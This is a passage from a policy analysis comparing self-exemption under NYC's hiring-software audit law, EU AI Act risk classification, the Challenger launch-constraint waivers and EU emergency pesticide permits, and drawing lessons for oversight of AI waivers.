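Outsiders have rarely been able to check whether an agency or an AI company was right to exempt itself, but they have checked self-exemptions under a few other rules. The closest comparison is New York City's law on hiring software, because each employer decides whether the law applies to them. The space shuttle program and the EU's pesticide rules are less similar, but investigators had much better evidence in those cases.

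### Hiring software in New York City

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool.

New York City's AI hiring law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

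The law applies if an employer ranks applicants by a software score that counts for 40%, an interview for 35% and a written test for 25%. If the employer changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the law no longer applies, although the software score still counts as much as the interview. The law's threshold resembles OMB's "principal basis" standard. Job applicants can't see the weights.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits and notices. In October and November 2023, the students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then verified what the students found and asked employers to correct any errors. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had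 posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer may have posted no audit because it does not use such a tool, or because it correctly decided that its tool has too little influence to count. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or prefer to keep its audit private. The students probably missed some audits too, since employers post them in places as different as page footers and careers FAQs.

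The researchers use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they don't know how many the law covers. Of the 267 employers, 14 had posted their audits. If only those 14 used covered tools, all of them had complied, but if 140 did, only one in ten had.

When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. If that was true, the law had changed the company's behaviour without producing an audit. A low number of audits can therefore result from some success as well as from evasion.

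Many of the employers who said they were exempt may also have been right. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, a guide by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that employers can "properly" say the law does not cover them as long as human managers play the predominant role in a decision. At least one employer published an audit anyway, with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

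The published audits look suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors said some clients paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

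Employers have a financial reason to decide that Local Law 144 does not apply to them. A violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a poor audit is evidence for the plaintiff. The law itself does not forbid biased tools. An employer with a fair tool loses little by accepting that the law applies, so biased tools, which applicants most need to know about, are the most likely to stay hidden from the public.

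The study's sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The law was also only a few months old at the time, but the number of public audits was still small after a year. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports.

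### The state's check on the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, DLA Piper reports. One company can have several problems, so 17 is not the number of companies that broke the law. The difference between the two reviews shows that an official review can miss most of what a second reviewer would question.

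The 32 companies were also an unusual sample. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took them from lists of companies that had published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Every company on the lists had therefore already acted as though the law covered it. The comparison measures how well the department checked the quality of audits, not how many employers that had not published audits should have done so. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their point weakens any claim that the Comptroller proved widespread evasion.

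The department relied mainly on complaints to find silent employers, and it received only two during the audit period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. Job seekers rarely know that software has rejected them, and those who tried to complain might not get through. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

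The department also had access to technical experts in another city office. But Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department did not consistently use them to determine whether a tool was covered. Experts were therefore unlikely to review an employer's claim to be outside the law.

In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. The first argument is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and receives two would see little evidence either way. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted an eleventh. It declined the two most likely to reach employers that had wrongly exempted themselves, which were to research why so few people complained and to set up a process for finding violations without complaints.

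Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making.

From October 2027, Connecticut's law will cover hiring software whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. This test is easier to meet than New York City's, so employers have fewer ways to exempt themselves. But the law requires less of the employers it covers, who only have to notify people about the tool and don't need a bias audit.

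### Sorting systems under the AI Act

Employers may misjudge whether a rule covers them because they want to avoid it or because the question is hard. Surveys on the EU's AI Act give some idea of how hard it is, since the people who classified AI systems for those surveys were not trying to avoid a fine.

appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business in March 2023, while the EU AI Act was still in draft. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) reports that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% could not be clearly classified. The unclear cases included systems for critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

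This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the draft rules changed and the study did not consider providers' own exemptions under Article 6(3). Some systems were also unclear only because the researchers had too little information about them, according to the notes to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*. A company classifying its own product would have that information.

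*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study by the same organisation's research institute, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, applied the final Act to the riskiest use of AI at each of 628 German AI startups. It could not classify 69 of these uses. The table gives results as shares of all cases, including the unclear ones.

| | 2023 study, draft Act | Later study, final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 106 business systems | 628 startups |
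| High-risk | 18% | 23% |
| Not high-risk | 42% | 66% |
| Unclear | 40% | 11% |
| Possible share of high-risk cases | 18–58% | 23–34% |

The last row shows how much the answer depends on the unclear cases. Under the draft, a company would have put 18% of these systems in the high-risk tier if it always chose the lighter reading, and 58% if it always chose the stricter one. In the later study, the gap is 11 percentage points. The clearer final text may explain part of the improvement, but the two samples are too different to tell how much. The institute also used legal experts, assisted by a language model whose answers people checked, while many startups would have to manage without a lawyer.

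Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, tested how people manage without that help. They built an online questionnaire based on the final Act and gave it to 78 employees of a global company, 67 of whom used it without an observer to classify an AI system. Of those 67, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of the 21 named the question about whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment, which can depend on any of 20 laws.

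The observers in the first round also saw people apply the rules too strictly. When asked whether their system was intended for a banned purpose, several participants instead considered how someone might misuse it. Honest confusion can therefore produce false alarms as well as false exemptions. A company trying to save money would tend to make mistakes only in favor of exemption, so a regulator could look for that pattern across many companies.

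Schnitzer and colleagues measured confidence and difficulty but did not check how many final classifications were right. The employees' answers also could not delay a launch or lead to a fine. Self-classification cannot be tested under real conditions until the high-risk rules begin in December 2027. Clearer guidance may help before then. The Commission published draft guidelines with examples of high-risk systems in May 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

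### The waivers before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep the gas in. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found that a NASA manager had waived a safety restriction on the boosters before six flights in a row.

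After a space shuttle flight in April 1985, engineers took apart one booster's nozzle joint and found that the first O-ring had never sealed and that gas had begun to erode the second. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and a committee there imposed a "launch constraint" in July. Mulloy then waived it for every later flight up to and including *Challenger*'s last.

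A 1980 Marshall letter required a constraint to remain until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it "will not occur" on the next flight. Mulloy described a looser test to the Commission, in which managers had to address the problem at the review before each launch and show that the latest damage was "within our experience base". New damage is a reason to stop under the written test. Mulloy's test makes similar damage easier to accept after each damaged flight that returns safely, because that flight adds to the experience base.

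The technical case for flying relied on a stronger leak test. NASA believed that putty in the nozzle joint had hidden the faulty ring during the original test, so it doubled the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch to blow through the putty and expose any ring that could not seal. But the test could leave holes in the putty, and Mulloy agreed that such holes were the main cause of erosion. Nozzle O-ring problems affected 12% of flights before an earlier pressure increase, 56% after it, and 88% at 200 pounds. The new test may well have caught bad rings, but it probably also made the damage more common.

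Six safe flights were weak evidence of safety. Even if each flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of six safe flights in a row would be 53% (0.9⁶).

NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management. But the Presidential Commission found that the senior officials who reviewed *Challenger*'s readiness knew nothing of the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the O-ring problem, but the records of the final review did not mention it. NASA's safety staff also provided little check. Nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference on the eve of the launch, in which the booster's manufacturer initially advised against flying in the cold.

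The waivers did not directly cause the accident, because they concerned the nozzle joint and the joint that failed was a field joint, which connects two sections of a booster. NASA had seen erosion in the field joints too but recorded no similar constraint, so they never needed a waiver. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis of the nozzle joint had proved wrong, the similar analysis of the field joint should also have been suspect.

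The Commission thought the launch would very probably not have gone ahead if the people who approved it had known all the facts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan was less sure that better reporting would have been enough. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that engineers and managers had gradually come to see O-ring damage as normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision looked reasonable because it departed only slightly from the one before.

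Some of the Commission's own evidence supports Vaughan. In February 1985, O-ring damage came up only once in a top-level review, where it was described as "acceptable". That August, a briefing at NASA headquarters identified the lack of a good second seal in the field joint as the most critical concern, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Senior managers may not have known about the waivers, but at least some people at headquarters had heard about the underlying danger, along with a reassuring explanation.

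This is one case, and investigators studied it because it ended in disaster. It can show how repeated waivers weaken a safety rule, but not how often this happens. NASA must also have granted many sensible waivers that nobody remembers.

### Emergency permits for banned pesticides

In 2018 the EU banned outdoor use of three neonicotinoid insecticides because they endanger bees. But EU pesticide law lets a national government permit an unapproved product for up to 120 days if no other reasonable means can contain a danger to crops. The government decides whether there is an emergency and must immediately inform the Commission and the other member states. It can therefore set aside an EU ban without asking first, though the exemption is not purely self-granted because it mostly releases farmers rather than the government itself.

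The European Food Safety Authority reviewed 17 emergency permits for pesticides on sugar beet, which 11 countries had granted in 2020 and 2021. In November 2021 it concluded that all 17 were justified, either because farmers had no alternative or because pests might become resistant to the alternatives. This is good evidence that frequent exemptions need not be dishonest. But the authority assessed whether farmers needed the products, which could still harm bees. It is also hard to call the permits exceptions if so many countries have the same emergency.

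In January 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-162/21 that a government cannot use the emergency clause to allow treated seeds that EU law has expressly prohibited. Two environmental groups and a beekeeper had challenged permits that Belgium granted for seeds treated with the banned insecticides. After the ruling, France dropped its plan for another such permit for sugar beet.

The two findings are compatible. The authority found that the permits met a real need, and the Court ruled that this need could not override an express ban. Without the Court's ruling, governments could have kept granting permits that were each well justified, and the ban would have had little effect on the crops where farmers most wanted the products.

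### What carries over to AI

New York City's experience shows that a regulator cannot calculate how many bodies have wrongly exempted themselves from any AI rule if it hears only from those that accept the rule. The city could have asked every employer above a certain size to state whether it used hiring software and to explain any claim that the software was not covered. Federal agencies already make a similar statement in their AI inventories when they decide that a use OMB presumes to be high-impact is not. The AI Act does not require such a statement from those relying on its national-security exclusion.

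An inspector should also start with the systems that are no longer under the rule. If OMB or an auditor checked only the uses that agencies call high-impact, it would repeat New York's mistake of reviewing only the companies that had already come forward. It would learn more about reclassification from a small random sample of the other uses than from a perfect review of every system still under the rule.

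NASA's experience suggests that a waiver should become harder to renew each time. An agency should have to show that it has reduced the problem, because another year without a known accident is weak evidence of safety. OMB's yearly certification does not require agencies to show such progress. The same reasoning applies to a pilot that an agency keeps extending because nothing has gone wrong so far.

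The shuttle comparison fits some kinds of AI better than others. NASA recovered its boosters and could measure the damage to a thousandth of an inch, yet it still persuaded itself to fly. A border agency that wrongly identifies a traveller may never find out, so it has even less reason to trust an uneventful record. But it can usually test its software on stored photographs without putting anyone at risk, so a skipped test is harder to excuse. Its errors are also likely to be small and frequent, so a modest sample can reveal them. An AI company worried about a rare catastrophe is closer to NASA's position, because a long run of safe releases may be weak evidence that the next model is safe.

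The pesticide review would be difficult to copy for AI waivers. The European Food Safety Authority could compare each permit with a known list of pests, crops and alternative treatments. An agency's claim that an AI safeguard would be an "unacceptable impediment" to its work is about its own operations, which outsiders know far less about. A reviewer would need access to the agency's staff and records to judge that claim.

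The Court's distinction between a justified exception and a permitted one is easier to transfer. A drafter can state that a waiver clause covers ordinary requirements but not outright prohibitions, as the 2024 US framework for national-security AI did. That limit is harder to enforce. The Belgian case reached the Court because two associations and a beekeeper could sue, but OMB's memorandum gives nobody that right.
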